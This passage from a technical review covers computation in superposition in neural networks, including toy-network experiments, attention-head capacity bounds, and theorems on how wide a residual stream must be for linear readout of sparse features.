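None of these theorems shows that gradient descent would find the weights. The most detailed evidence on this comes from a dispute about small networks, which Shi and colleagues review. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to output ReLU(zᵢ) for each of 100 sparse features. The trained network reached a lower loss than the obvious strategy of computing 50 of these outputs perfectly and ignoring the rest, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had neurons.

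Bhagat and colleagues (2026) found another explanation. The network's residual connection and fixed random embedding mixed the features slightly, so the task was equivalent to producing ReLU(z) + Mz, where the matrix M describes the mixing and makes part of the target linear. When they set M to zero, the advantage over the obvious strategy disappeared, even in a network first trained with the mixing. The advantage peaked at a mixing strength near 0.03, within a tested range of 0 to 0.08. These were single runs, and a hand-built solution that exploited the mixing reproduced the pattern but not the full loss, so part of the mechanism remains unexplained. Even so, the original result is no longer good evidence of computation in superposition.

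Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the residual connection and changed the loss. With squared error, the network's behavior matched the obvious strategy. The standard deviation of the errors across features, divided by their mean, was 0.999. It would be exactly 1 if half the features had no error and the other half had equal errors. When they instead raised the errors to powers between 2.5 and 8, this ratio fell to between 0.028 and 0.046, so the network was handling all 100 features about equally well. Higher powers penalize large errors more, which discourages dropping features.

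In the network trained with the fourth power, each feature used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. Moving one feature's activation pattern to the neurons of another switched the strongest output to the second feature in every pair tested. Replacing the weights with a simple pattern described by three numbers raised the loss by only 13%, while three alternative explanations gave losses 26 to 56 times as high as the trained network's. The outputs averaged about 81% of the correct strength.

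The fourth-power network seems to compute with shared neurons, in a pattern that resembles the random connections in the AND construction. But the outcome depended on the loss, and language models train on neither loss. The network also didn't have to combine features or pass its results through further layers. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) report results closer to the theory. They trained two-layer networks on sparse pairwise ANDs and found signs of the output channels in the learned weights, though again only in small networks.

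The evidence from language models is thinner. Hänni and colleagues cite, as weak evidence of a correction mechanism, an experiment on GPT-2 small by Heimersheim and Mendel (2023), in which small changes to the activations had little effect on the output. A correction mechanism would produce this result, but a network could also be insensitive to small changes for other reasons.

### Readable but unused

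Hänni and colleagues proved that a linear probe can be trained to detect when two features are both active (their AND) from the output of a layer with random weights. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that a model computes the AND and uses it.

The AND of two features can be read from a layer with random input weights and no biases. For any two features, the neurons split into those where both features have weights of the same sign and those where the signs differ. When both features are active, equal signs reinforce each other and opposite signs partly cancel. If the weights follow a standard normal distribution and nothing else is active, the neurons in the first group then output about 0.80 on average and those in the second about 0.33. When only one of the two features is active, both groups average about 0.40. The difference between the group averages, suitably scaled, therefore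 gives the AND. With enough neurons, this works for every pair at once, with an error of about 1/√d. A version for superposed inputs allows m to be any fixed power of d. The layer was not trained, and no later layer relies on these readings.

This could explain why Marks (2024) found that linear probes on language models can detect the XOR of arbitrary concepts (one or the other is present, but not both), even though the models are unlikely to need most of these combinations. Hänni and colleagues caution that a direction a sparse autoencoder finds in the activations may also play no part in what the model does next.

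Only an intervention can show that a model uses a feature. To show that a model uses the AND of "black" and "cat", a researcher would have to change the reading of the AND without changing the readings of "black" and "cat", and then check that the model's later computation changes as it would if the model used the AND.

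## 2025: how many relations attention can match

The AND of "black" and "cat" combines two features of the same token. An attention head also matches pairs of features, but one belongs to the attending token and the other to a token it may attend to. For example, a head might attend from a first name to a surname. When features are superposed, interference limits how many such pairs a head can match.

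### How interference enters the score

Leaving out the scaling by √d_h, the score for looking from token s to token t is (W_Q xₛ) · (W_K xₜ). If M stands for the product W_Qᵀ W_K, the score becomes

xₛᵀ M xₜ

This is a bilinear form, which means that it is linear in each of the two vectors separately. M has d × d entries, but its rank is at most d_h, the length of the query and key. Writing both vectors as sums of feature directions gives one term for each pair of active features:

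score = Σ zᵢ(s) zⱼ(t) (aᵢᵀ M aⱼ), summed over features i active at s and j active at t

Ideally, aᵢᵀ M aⱼ would be 1 for every pair that the head should match and 0 for every other pair. With superposed features, the unwanted pairs also contribute.

With the three directions at 120 degrees, a false match can score as high as a true one. Suppose a head should attend from tokens with feature 1 to other tokens with feature 1. The simplest choice, M = a₁a₁ᵀ, multiplies the two tokens' readings of feature 1. If only feature 1 is active at both tokens, the score is 1. But if features 2 and 3 are active at both tokens, each reading is −1, and the score is again 1, even though neither token has feature 1. Queries and keys have no ReLU to set the negative readings to zero.

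### Checking a list of feature pairs

*Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* (Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni, 2024) estimates how many feature pairs an attention head can check. In the paper's task, a head has a list of feature pairs, and its score should equal the number of listed pairs that are present. One example is a head that attends from a preposition to a noun.

If the feature directions are perpendicular, M can be a sum of terms aᵢaⱼᵀ, one for each listed pair. Each term has rank 1, so a head can generally check only about d_h pairs. Some lists need fewer terms. For instance, a head can attend from any first name to any surname with a single term, the sum of the first-name directions times the transpose of the sum of the surname directions.

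Vaintrob and colleagues found that a head can check many more pairs if it tolerates some error. They add a term for every pair, however many there are, and then use a random projection to reduce the rank to d_h, rescaled so that a listed pair still scores about 1. If each token has one active feature, each absent pair typically adds an error of about 1/√(d·d_h). For m′ listed pairs, the errors add up to about

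√(m′/(d·d_h))

The noise reaches the size of the signal when m′ is about d·d_h, or roughly one pair per weight. For d = 4,096 and d_h = 128, this is about 524,000 pairs, compared with 128 for the exact method. Keeping the noise to a fifth of the signal limits the number of pairs to about 21,000. But k active features at each token multiply the noise by k, which divides the limit by k². With ten active features per token, the limit falls to about 210 pairs, which is hardly better than the exact method. The estimate assumes random directions and omits logarithmic factors. Vaintrob and colleagues also report high interference at widths of a few hundred.

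Pairs can be far easier to match if a single linear map takes every feature on the list to its partner. M can then approximate the map itself, and the noise stays near 1/√d_h however many pairs there are. The simplest case is the identity map, which makes a head look for tokens that share features with the current one. A head could even arrive at this map by memorising pairs. As it learns to match each feature with itself, the sum of the terms aᵢaᵢᵀ approaches a multiple of the identity matrix, so the head also matches features it never memorised.

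A trained head may not spread its errors as evenly as a random projection does. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) describes toy heads with a key width of 5 handling up to ten feature pairs. The query-key matrix of such a head has rank 5, so it splits into five independent parts, each linking one query direction to one key direction. With more than five pairs, most parts still handled a single feature, and the extra features mainly shared the weakest part.

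### Recovering a graph

Vaintrob and colleagues found that their constructions for both attention and MLP layers stopped at about one pair per weight, and asked whether a deeper result explained this limit. Adler gave an answer for attention in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025), using a counting argument like the one he and Shavit had used for MLP layers.

Adler's task has m items, each with a fixed vector of length d, and m′ one-way relations between them. The weights have to encode the directed graph that these items and relations form. The layer receives a context made up of any selection of the items, one per token. For each item in the context, it must identify the other items there that the item is related to. If the relations link countries to capitals and the context is "France, Tokyo, Paris", the layer should match France with Paris and nothing else. The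 weights must work for every context, and such weights must exist for every graph with m′ relations.

Adler measures the size of the layer by its total key dimension,

D_K = number of heads × d_h

because the number of query and key weights and most of the cost of computing scores depend on this product. In the main version of the model, the layer takes the highest score from any head and reports a relation if it exceeds a threshold. Taking the maximum is a simple substitute for the competition that softmax creates. If the layer added the heads' scores instead, all the heads together would be equivalent to one head of width D_K, and splitting them would make no difference.

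The lower bound comes from counting graphs. There are m(m − 1) possible relations, and describing which m′ of them are present takes about m′ log(m²/m′) bits. The layer has 2 × d × D_K query and key weights. Adler requires every score to clear the threshold by a fixed margin, so tiny changes to the weights don't change the graph, and each weight holds only a limited number of useful bits. It follows that

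D_K ≥ constant × (m′/d) × log(m²/m′)

This explains the limit of about one pair per weight for arbitrary lists. Pairs related by a single linear map can exceed it because describing the map takes far less information than listing the pairs. As with the MLP bound, the argument does not involve interference. The width d is in the denominator because each key dimension has d weights for the query and d for the key, so a wider residual stream needs fewer key dimensions.

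### Random signatures

Adler also constructed layers that come close to the bound. Suppose every item has exactly one target and is the target of exactly one other item, so that m′ = m. If the item vectors are perpendicular, one head is enough. Each item gets a random signature, a list of d_h entries that are each +1 or −1. An item's key is its own signature, and its query is its target's signature. The correct target then scores exactly d_h, while any other item typically scores about ±√d_h. If d_h is 128, those scores are 128 and about ±11. A d_h proportional to log m is enough to keep all pairs on the correct side of a threshold at d_h/2.

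When the item vectors overlap, the query and key weights first have to work out which item a vector represents. They do this by taking its dot product with the vectors of all the items assigned to the head. The correct item gives 1, and each of the others gives an error of about 1/√d. Every query and key therefore contains faint copies of many wrong signatures. If a head is responsible for B items, multiplying these errors together gives noise of up to about

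(B/d) × √(d_h log m)

against a signal of d_h. If each head handles d items, a width proportional to log m is still enough. The layer needs m/d such heads, for a total key dimension of about (m/d) log m, which matches the lower bound up to a constant. A single head would have to handle all m items, which takes a width of about (m/d)² log m. If there are eight times as many items as dimensions, the single head needs about eight times the total key dimension of the smaller heads, again ignoring constants.

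If items have several targets, Adler divides the relations into groups in which each item is a source at most once and a target at most once, and assigns each group to a head. This construction still matches the lower bound unless a few items have very many relations or the graph is very dense. For layers with ordinary softmax and one target per item, Adler's construction needs an extra factor of log m because the target has to stand out against all the distractors.

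### Whether one target needs several heads

By Adler's argument, using several heads helps even if every token has only one target, because smaller groups of items cause less interference within each head. This reason is separate from the common explanation that a token may need to look at several others at once.

However, Adler's calculation covers only one way of building a single head and doesn't rule out better ones. The construction by Vaintrob and colleagues seems to be better. It compares the vector with all the listed features on one side only, and applies a random projection to the vector on the other. The errors therefore enter once instead of being multiplied by a second set of errors. By their noise estimate, a single head needs a width of about (m/d) log m, the same as Adler's total for many heads.

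This works only if the required width is less than d, because a d × d matrix M has rank at most d, so longer keys add nothing. With d = 4,096, base-2 logarithms and a constant of 1, a single head reaches this limit at around 850,000 items. Several heads can go further because the maximum of several bilinear forms can express more than a single one can. The theory therefore supports using several heads when items greatly outnumber dimensions, but supports it less strongly when the number of items is moderate.

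### Where the transitions fall

Adler tested the predictions by training small layers with fixed random item vectors. In the first experiments, each item had one target, m ranged from 64 to 512 and d from 16 to 64. Contexts contained 16 items. The measure was F1, which reaches 1 only if the layer finds every relation and reports no false ones. As D_K grew, F1 rose sharply within a narrow range. The smallest D_K at which the average F1 reached 0.99 was close to

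1.19 × (m log m)/d

The fit explained 94% of the variation in these thresholds. Excluding three cases with d = 16 raised this to 99% and gave a constant of 0.97. In a separate series with m/d fixed at 8, the threshold rose only slowly as m grew to 4,096, as the logarithm predicts.

The best number of heads grew roughly in proportion to m/d, and the best heads were narrow, with widths between 5 and 24. In some settings, including 512 items in 64 dimensions and 256 items in 32, a single head often failed to reach 0.99 at any size tested. In both cases the rank of M should already limit a single head, so these results don't show whether interference within the head also contributed.

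Another series kept 128 items and 32 dimensions but gave each item more targets. The threshold for total key dimension rose in proportion to the number of relations, at about 0.46 × (m′/d) log₂ m, which gives about 26 for two targets per item, 52 for four and 206 for sixteen. A single head levelled off well below perfect performance with two targets per item, and two heads did the same with four.

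Using several heads still helped when Adler added softmax and a value pathway, and then in a complete transformer block with frozen GPT-2 embeddings. The block had to learn a retrieval task that required attending to only one target.

This last result shows that the advantage isn't limited to random item vectors. Interference could be the cause, but training may have missed a better single-head solution. Real embeddings may also overlap more than random vectors do.

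### A million relations

Suppose a layer must match a million items to one target each, with d = 4,096. Then m²/m′ is also a million, and its base-2 logarithm is about 20. With the constant set to 1, the required total key dimension is

(1,000,000/4,096) × 19.9 ≈ 4,900

A layer with 32 heads of width 128 has a total key dimension of 4,096. That seems slightly too small, but the comparison depends entirely on the constant:

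| Source of the constant | Required total key dimension |
|---|---|
| Lower bound, if each weight holds 8 useful bits | 330 |
| Fit with several targets per item (0.46, base-2 logarithm) | 2,200 |
| Fit with one target per item (1.19, natural logarithm) | 4,000 |
| Constant set to 1, base-2 logarithm | 4,900 |
| Fit with one target per item (1.19, base-2 logarithm) | 5,800 |

The fit with one target per item appears twice because Adler doesn't state the base of the logarithm in it. Both fits come from networks with at most a few thousand items, so applying them to a million items is a large extrapolation. The layer may have more than ten times the capacity it needs, or too little. Without the constant, the formula can't show whether a real model is near its limit.

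Nobody knows how many relations a real layer has to match. Adler considers the number impossible to observe directly in large models, because their heads superpose many relations and behave differently in different contexts. Some of the relations may also follow a linear map and take up little capacity.

The theory covers one layer, while a real model can spread its relations over dozens. It also assigns one item to each token, but a real token has many active features, which add interference. According to the estimate for feature pairs, this interference can matter more than the number of relations. The constructions assume that item vectors are nearly perpendicular, and Adler didn't measure how closely trained embeddings meet this condition.

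Adler's bounds also cover only matching. After a head finds the right token, it must still copy information from that token into the current one, where later layers must read it. The experiments with a value pathway test whether this copying works in small cases, but don't establish how much information the pathway can carry. Vaintrob and colleagues sketch a construction for the copying step that uses about one instruction per weight. They warn that a head often averages values from several tokens, which could make too many features active at once.

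### Fewer, wider heads in language models

Adler notes that large models do use many fairly narrow heads. GPT-3, for example, has 96 per layer. But designers may have chosen this for other reasons, and wider heads did better in a direct test on language models, at least at finding information in long texts.

Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, trained models with 0.6 billion and 3 billion parameters from scratch. Within each size, the main models differed only in how some of their attention layers divided a fixed total key dimension into heads. The layers concerned were those that can look at the whole text. The models then took a set of retrieval tests on texts of 4,000 to 262,000 tokens:

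| Heads in the 3-billion-parameter model | Retrieval score after long-text training | Retrieval score after further fine-tuning | Average on short tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 of width 128 | 35.9 | 48.3 | 49.7 |
| 16 of width 256 | 36.7 | 51.8 | 48.6 |
| 8 of width 512 | 50.9 | 58.5 | 50.5 |

All three have a total key dimension of 4,096. The smaller models ranked in the same order, with average scores of 31.3, 35.5 and 41.2. Each average covers only three runs, which varied a lot. The larger models had one run each. Among the smaller models, widening only the queries and keys to 512 gave a score of 37.8, while widening only the values gave 31.3. This suggests that the main difficulty was finding the right token.

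These results are consistent with Adler's theorem because the tasks differ. Many of the retrieval tests require a model to find text matching a given cue. This is closer to matching identical features than to storing a million arbitrary relations, so a single linear map may perform most of the matching. The noise would then be about 1/√d_h, and only wider heads would reduce it. For a match that scores 1, the strongest of 262,000 random distractors would score about 0.4 at head width 128 and 0.2 at head width 512.

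Less noise in the scores is probably only part of the explanation. Tokui and colleagues repeated the long-text training of the smaller models with all the attention weight matrices frozen. Retrieval scores still improved by 7.4 points with heads of width 512 and 4.0 points with width 256, but not at all with width 128. Training the attention matrices as well added only about two points in each case. Most of the extra benefit of wide heads therefore came from changes elsewhere, including the embeddings and MLP layers. These parts may have learned to write information in a form that the existing queries and keys could match, and wider heads seem to have made this easier.

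## 2026: the extra width that linear readout demands

Attention heads and MLP neurons both start with dot products, and the constructions of 2024 and 2025 work only if those dot products are accurate enough. In a paper for the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory, Garg and colleagues nearly settled how wide the residual stream must be for this in the most demanding case, where every feature has to be readable on every sparse input. The required width grows almost as fast as the square of k, the number of active features. In compressed sensing, where the decoder can adapt to each input, it grows only in proportion to k.

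### Writing linearly and reading linearly

The "linear representation hypothesis" is the common idea that language models store features linearly. Garg and colleagues split it into a claim about writing (linear representation) and a claim about reading (linear accessibility).

Linear representation lets researchers change a model's behaviour by adding a feature's direction to its activations, while linear accessibility lets them detect the feature with a linear probe. Sparse autoencoders rely on both properties.

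The theorem concerns the smallest width d for which some representation vectors (the columns of A) and some probe vectors bᵢ satisfy

|bᵢ · Az − zᵢ| < ε

for every feature i and every list z with at most k nonzero values, all between −1 and 1. The vectors can be anything, so a lower bound on d holds however a model was trained. But the same probes have to work for every input, including the combination of k features that happens to interfere most. Garg and colleagues prove that

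- a width of about k² log m is sufficient, and
- a width of about (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary.

Both formulas leave out a factor that depends on ε. Apart from such factors, the gap between them is little more than log k when k is much smaller than m.

### Why k² log m dimensions are enough

The proof of sufficiency uses the same vector to write and to read each feature. Choose every coordinate of every vector at random, either +1/√d or −1/√d. Each vector then has length exactly 1, so a feature that is active alone reads correctly. The dot product of two different vectors is an average of d random signs, which is usually close to zero. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, the probability that its size exceeds μ is at most

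2 exp(−dμ²/2)

With about m²/2 pairs of features, the probability that any pair exceeds μ is at most m² exp(−dμ²/2). Now set μ = ε/k. At most k active features interfere with a reading, and each contributes less than ε/k, so the total error is less than ε. To keep the probability of failure below δ, it is enough to have

d = (2k²/ε²) × (2 ln m + ln(1/δ))

The required width grows with the square of k because doubling k halves the overlap each pair can have, and halving the typical overlap of random vectors takes four times as many dimensions. The number of features matters much less, because large overlaps become exponentially rarer as d grows.

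This argument allows for the worst case, in which all k overlaps are as large as possible and have the same sign. It also uses the same vector for reading and writing. A better design might conceivably avoid the square.

### Why nearly as many are necessary

The lower bound shows that no design can do much better. Its proof uses the m × m matrix of overlaps bᵢ · aⱼ between probes and representation vectors. The diagonal entries must be within ε of 1, since each probe has to read its feature correctly when that feature is active alone. The other entries must be small enough that no k of them in the same row add up to ε. The matrix is therefore close to the identity, but its rank is at most d.

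Alon, in *Perturbed identity matrices have high rank*, shows why these requirements conflict. Take an n × n symmetric matrix with ones on the diagonal and no other entry larger than η in size. Its eigenvalues add up to n. If the rank is d, at most d of them are nonzero, and their squares must then add up to at least n²/d. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squared entries, which is at most n + n(n − 1)η². It follows that

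d ≥ n / (1 + (n − 1)η²)

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, prove a version that doesn't require symmetry and so covers probes that differ from the representation vectors.

However large n is, this inequality never requires more than about 1/η² dimensions. Alon gets a stronger result by raising every entry of the matrix to a power. The ones stay the same and the small entries shrink, while the rank grows by a limited amount. For example, squaring the entries of a matrix of rank d gives a matrix of rank at most d(d + 1)/2. If n is a million and η is 0.1, the simple inequality gives d ≥ 100. After squaring, the small entries are at most 0.01, so the new matrix has rank at least 9,900, and d must be at least 141. With the best choice of power, the bound becomes

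d ≥ constant × log n / (η² log(1/η))

which keeps growing with n. Setting η = ε/k turns 1/η² into k²/ε² and accounts for the division by log k in the theorem.

On its own, this result guarantees only one overlap larger than ε/k, which does little harm. To exceed the permitted error, k such overlaps have to fall in the same row. Garg and colleagues get there in four steps:

1. They apply Alon's result to every group of m/(4k + 1) features. If d is too small, every such group contains a pair with an overlap larger than ε/k.
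2. They draw a graph with a point for each feature and a line between any two features with such an overlap. Turán's theorem, a classic result about graphs, gives the minimum number of lines when every group of a certain size contains one. Here the minimum is 2km.
3. Each line stands for at least one large entry in the matrix. With 2km large entries in m rows, some row has at least 2k of them.
4. At least k of those entries have the same sign. If the corresponding k features are active with value 1 and the row's own feature is inactive, its reading is wrong by more than k × ε/k = ε.

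The proof relies on one feature and one set of k others that make its reading inaccurate. With random directions, the error from such a set can be very large. If a million features share 4,096 dimensions, the hundred that overlap most with a given probe would together shift its reading by about 6, when the true value is 0 or 1.

Alon's result applies only if the groups are large enough, which requires m > 5k³/ε². For a million features and ε = 0.5, the theorem applies only up to k = 36. Garg and colleagues consider this restriction unimportant because they mainly have in mind k no larger than about log m, which is about 14 for a million features.

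### Adding a ReLU

An MLP neuron adds a bias to its dot product and applies a nonlinear function, and it may only need to detect whether a feature is present, which is easier than reading its value. With the three directions at 120 degrees, an active feature has a reading of 1 if it is alone and 0.5 if one other feature is active. An inactive feature has a reading of 0 or below, and this can be off by as much as 1, because the reading is −1 when the other two features are active. A threshold of 0.25 still detects each feature perfectly when up to two are active, but it fails when all three are.

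Garg and colleagues prove that thresholds don't change how the required width grows. Suppose features are either present (1) or absent (0), and each has a probe and a threshold that its reading exceeds exactly when the feature is present. Scale the probe so that the feature reads 1 when it is alone. The threshold must then be below 1. It must also be at least 0, because an empty input reads 0. If d is too small, the same argument as before finds a probe with k large overlaps of the same sign. If they are positive, those k features together push the reading to 1 or more without the feature itself, which is a false alarm. If they are negative, k − 1 of them can cancel the feature when it is present, and the neuron misses it. (The published proof spells out only the positive case. The negative one needs overlaps of 1/(k − 1) instead of 1/k, which makes no difference to the rate.)

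A bias only moves the threshold. A ReLU, or any other function that never decreases, can't reverse the order of the dot products. If the neuron's output is positive exactly when the feature is present, its dot product must be higher on every input with the feature than on every input without it. The neuron is therefore no better at detecting the feature than a threshold on that dot product.

Shi and colleagues write that the lower bound doesn't apply to decoders with additional nonlinear computation. This is true of decoders that combine several neurons or take several steps, but the bound still applies to yes-or-no features when the decoder adds only a single monotone function. Features with graded values are even harder to detect. Borobia and colleagues point out that no threshold works for them unless active values have some minimum size, because a feature with a value close to zero looks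 the same as an inactive one.

The result also matters for sparse autoencoders, whose encoders usually consist of one linear step and a simple nonlinearity. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* classes the standard versions as linear decoders for this reason. This is convincing for encoders that use a ReLU. But some autoencoders keep only the largest few readings, so whether one reading is kept depends on the others. The corollary doesn't directly apply to these, because it covers functions that act on each reading separately.

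### Nearly parallel directions

It would be natural to conclude that features need nearly perpendicular directions. Garg and colleagues show that they don't. Start with nearly perpendicular vectors c₁, …, cₘ, one for each feature, and two further vectors, a\* and b\*, that are nearly perpendicular to these and to each other. Then write and read the features with

aᵢ = cᵢ + λa\*, bᵢ = cᵢ + λb\*

All the representation vectors share a large component along a\*, so they point in almost the same direction. The probes likewise share a component along b\*. But b\* is nearly perpendicular to a\*, so the shared components hardly affect the readings. In four dimensions, with λ = 3, the construction can be made exact for two features:

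| | Representation vector | Probe vector |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | (1, 0, 3, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 3) |
| Feature 2 | (0, 1, 3, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 3) |

The two representation vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.9, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Each feature's probe has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with that feature's representation vector, yet it outputs exactly 1 on its own feature and 0 on the other.

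A researcher therefore needs to know the reading weights, as well as the angles between representation vectors, to tell how much features interfere when a layer reads them. A feature can also have both a representation vector and a probe vector, and the two can differ. This bears on a debate about sparse autoencoders, which use one set of weights to read a feature and another to write it, over which set gives the feature's true direction.

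Long vectors make this freedom possible. In the example, each vector has a length of about 3.2. Garg and colleagues show that if no representation or probe vector is longer than γ, then

cosine of the angle between aᵢ and bᵢ ≥ (1 − ε)/γ²

With vectors no longer than 1 and a very small permitted error, each feature's probe must point in almost the same direction as its representation vector, and the representation vectors of different features must be almost perpendicular. The restriction is looser at realistic errors. With γ = 1 and ε = 0.01, two representation vectors can have a cosine of up to about 0.15. The limit rises to around 0.55 at ε = 0.1, and there is no limit at ε = 0.5.

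The extreme arrangements have drawbacks that could make a trained network less likely to use them. A longer probe picks up more of any noise in the residual stream, and a large shared component accounts for most of the vector's length. With λ = 3 and a hundred active features, the shared component makes the vector about 30 times as long. Normalisation then shrinks every reading by the same factor, so any later errors distort the readings more.

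### A million features in 4,096 dimensions

Barin-Pacela and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a million features, of which 100 are active at once. They write that nonlinear recovery requires only about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical transformer width of 4,096 "comfortably exceeds the former but falls far short of the latter". The figures come from putting m and k into the two formulas:

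k ln(m/k) = 100 × 9.21 ≈ 920

(k²/ln k) × ln(m/k) = (10,000/4.61) × 9.21 = 20,000

Both calculations set the unknown constant to 1, and the second also ignores ε, though the required width depends heavily on it. The lower bound of Garg and colleagues doesn't cover this case either. With these values of m and k, it applies only when ε is greater than 2.24, but always reporting 0 achieves an error of 1 without reading anything. For ε = 0.5, the theorem would need more than 20 million features to apply.

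The proof of sufficiency does have explicit constants. With ε = 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, it gives

(2 × 100²/0.5²) × (2 ln 1,000,000 + ln 100) ≈ 2.6 million

This is more dimensions than there are features, so giving each feature its own dimension would use fewer. A more careful version of the same proof bounds the sum of the k overlaps directly instead of bounding each overlap separately. This lowers the figure to about 880,000, which is still not much below the number of features.

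A usable lower bound comes from the simpler rank inequality. If no k overlaps in a row can add up to ε, then the root-mean-square overlap in that row can't be larger than ε/k (as long as m is greater than k²). Allowing for diagonal entries as low as 1 − ε, the inequality of Borobia and colleagues then gives

d ≥ m / (1 + (m − 1)ε² / ((1 − ε)²k²))

For the example with ε = 0.5, this comes to about 9,900 dimensions. Detecting yes-or-no features with thresholds takes nearly as many, about 9,700.

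| Calculation for m = 1,000,000 and k = 100 | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Nonlinear recovery, constant set to 1 | 920 |
| Linear recovery, necessary at ε = 0.5 by the rank inequality | 9,900 |
| Linear recovery, formula for the lower bound with constant set to 1 | 20,000 |
| Linear recovery, formula for the upper bound with constant set to 1 | 138,000 |
| Linear recovery, sufficient at ε = 0.5 by the careful version of the proof | 880,000 |
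| Linear recovery, sufficient at ε = 0.5 by the proof of Garg and colleagues | 2,600,000 |

Barin-Pacela and colleagues are therefore right that a width of 4,096 is too small for linear recovery in the worst case, at least for errors up to 0.5. But the width required at ε = 0.5 could be anywhere between 9,900 and 880,000, so the figure of 20,000 is not an established threshold. The required width also rises steeply as the permitted error falls. At ε = 0.1, the rank inequality gives a minimum of about 450,000 dimensions, or nearly one for every two features.

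The figure for nonlinear recovery is less misleading, though probably too low. In simulations by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, recovery began to succeed at about twice the formula's width. Here that would be around 1,840, which is still well below 4,096.

Even a nonlinear decoder sometimes needs about k² dimensions. *Separating Oblivious and Adaptive Models of Variable Selection* (2026) examines how many measurements it takes to minimize the largest error in any single value. About k log m are enough for one signal fixed in advance, but any algorithm needs at least about k² for a guarantee that covers every sparse signal. This doesn't contradict basis pursuit's exact recovery with about k log(m/k) dimensions, which assumes x is an exact sum of k features. In a real residual stream, x probably also contains noise and many weakly active features, so the worst-case advantage of nonlinear decoding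 may depend on how the error is measured.

### Which features a layer has to read

Garg and colleagues require all m features to be readable, but a layer with d₂ neurons computes only d₂ dot products. If the residual stream has width 4,096 and the MLP layer has four times as many neurons, the layer has 16,384 neurons and can't read a million features individually. Does the limit still matter if the layer needs only some of the features?

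The limit does constrain a layer that needs to read enough features. If each of the 16,384 neurons reads a different feature, and up to 100 of these features can be active together, the rank inequality still requires about 6,200 dimensions for these features alone at ε = 0.5.

A model could do much better by favouring a small set of features, for example by reserving a dimension for each of its thousand most important ones and reading those perfectly. This arrangement would still fail the theorem's criterion, which depends on the feature with the worst reading. A violation of the bound therefore means that some features are hard to read for some inputs, and those features could matter very little.

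### Many features, but few at once

The theorem is encouraging about the total number of features. At a fixed k and ε, the number that a stream can hold in linearly readable form grows exponentially with its width. According to the proof of sufficiency, this number is at least about

exp(dε²/(4k²))

With ε = 0.5 and four active features, a width of 4,096 is enough for almost 9 million features. Doubling the width to 8,192 squares that number, to about 79 trillion. But if the number of active features doubles to eight, almost 9 million features require a width of 16,384. Shi and colleagues write that the obstruction concerns "simultaneous activity and uniform error", not the total number of linearly readable features.

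The limit on simultaneous activity can be put more simply. When m is much greater than k², the rank inequality at ε = 0.5 reduces to roughly

k ≤ √d

which is 64 for a width of 4,096. With a million features, this width certainly allows linear reading of every combination of up to five active features, by the careful version of the proof, and certainly doesn't allow it for 65. The range in between remains open.

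Garg and colleagues assume that k is at most about log m, which would put a million features near the lower half of this range. Some interpretability researchers allow for more active features. Borobia and colleagues examined several sparse autoencoders that use 64 active features per token for Pythia-160m, a small language model with a width of 768. The largest has about 65,000 features. If those numbers are roughly right for the model itself, the limit at ε = 0.5 is 27 active features, less than half the autoencoder's 64. No set of linear probes would then work for every combination of 64 features, although a width of about k log m is enough for any one combination chosen without regard to the features' directions.

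## What typical inputs need, and what layers actually read

The worst-case bound depends on the k features that interfere most with a single reading, and an ordinary sentence is unlikely to activate exactly those k. If which features are active is unrelated to how their directions overlap, most of the interference cancels out. The width a layer needs then grows in proportion to k, instead of nearly k².

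### Why most interference cancels

Enrico Vompa proves this in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*. The proof fixes a set of k active features, then gives every feature a random direction of length 1, used to both write and read it. The error in reading feature i is the sum of the terms zⱼ (aᵢ · aⱼ) from the other active features. Each dot product is as likely to be positive as negative and has a variance of 1/d. The variances of independent terms add, so if no value zⱼ exceeds 1, the total variance is at most k/d. The typical error is therefore about √(k/d), rather than k times the largest overlap as in the worst case.

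Errors much larger than √(k/d) are very rare. The probability that a given reading is off by ε or more is at most

2 exp(−dε²/(2k))

Adding this up over all m features gives the required width. The probability that any reading at all is off by ε or more stays below δ if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) × ln(2m/δ)

For a million features, ε = 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, this comes to about 1,500 dimensions for k = 10 and 15,300 for k = 100. A width of 4,096 is enough for 26 active features, but the proven worst-case guarantee at that width covers only five.

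The rate was already known from hyperdimensional computing, which stores a set of items as the sum of long random vectors. Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing (2020) also get a width of order k log m in *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing*, requiring only that the summed overlaps of a given set are small with high probability. An earlier analysis, *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017), found that retrieval accuracy depends on the ratio of dimensions to stored items, so capacity grows in proportion to width. Vompa's version also allows features to have different values.

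The typical-case and worst-case results are compatible because there are so many possible sets. A million features contain about 3 × 10⁵³ sets of ten. Even if only one set in a trillion fails, more than 10⁴¹ sets fail.

Vompa's theorem fixes the active features and draws the directions at random, but in a trained model the directions are fixed and the inputs vary. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) prove a result for fixed directions and random inputs. They use the decoder of the 2022 toy models, with a ReLU and a bias, and features that are either present or absent. The directions can be any fixed set with small overlaps that spreads nearly evenly over the space. If each feature is active independently with the same probability, the decoder identifies exactly the active features with high probability, as long as their expected number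 is at most of order d/log m. For a decoder that must work on every input, the guarantee for random directions covers only about √(d/log m) active features.

Neither theorem describes real text, where features occur together in patterns that also affect which directions the model learns during training. Vompa concedes that the connection to language models "remains speculative".

### Simulations

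Vompa tested the theory with random directions, running 40,000 trials for each combination of settings. The number of active features, k, ranged from 2 to 24, the total number of features from 512 to 4,096, and the width, d, from 64 to 512. Vompa compared the observed failure rates with a normal approximation that gives each error a variance of k/d. The approximation became more accurate as failures became rarer, down to 0.25%, the lowest rate the trials could measure reliably.

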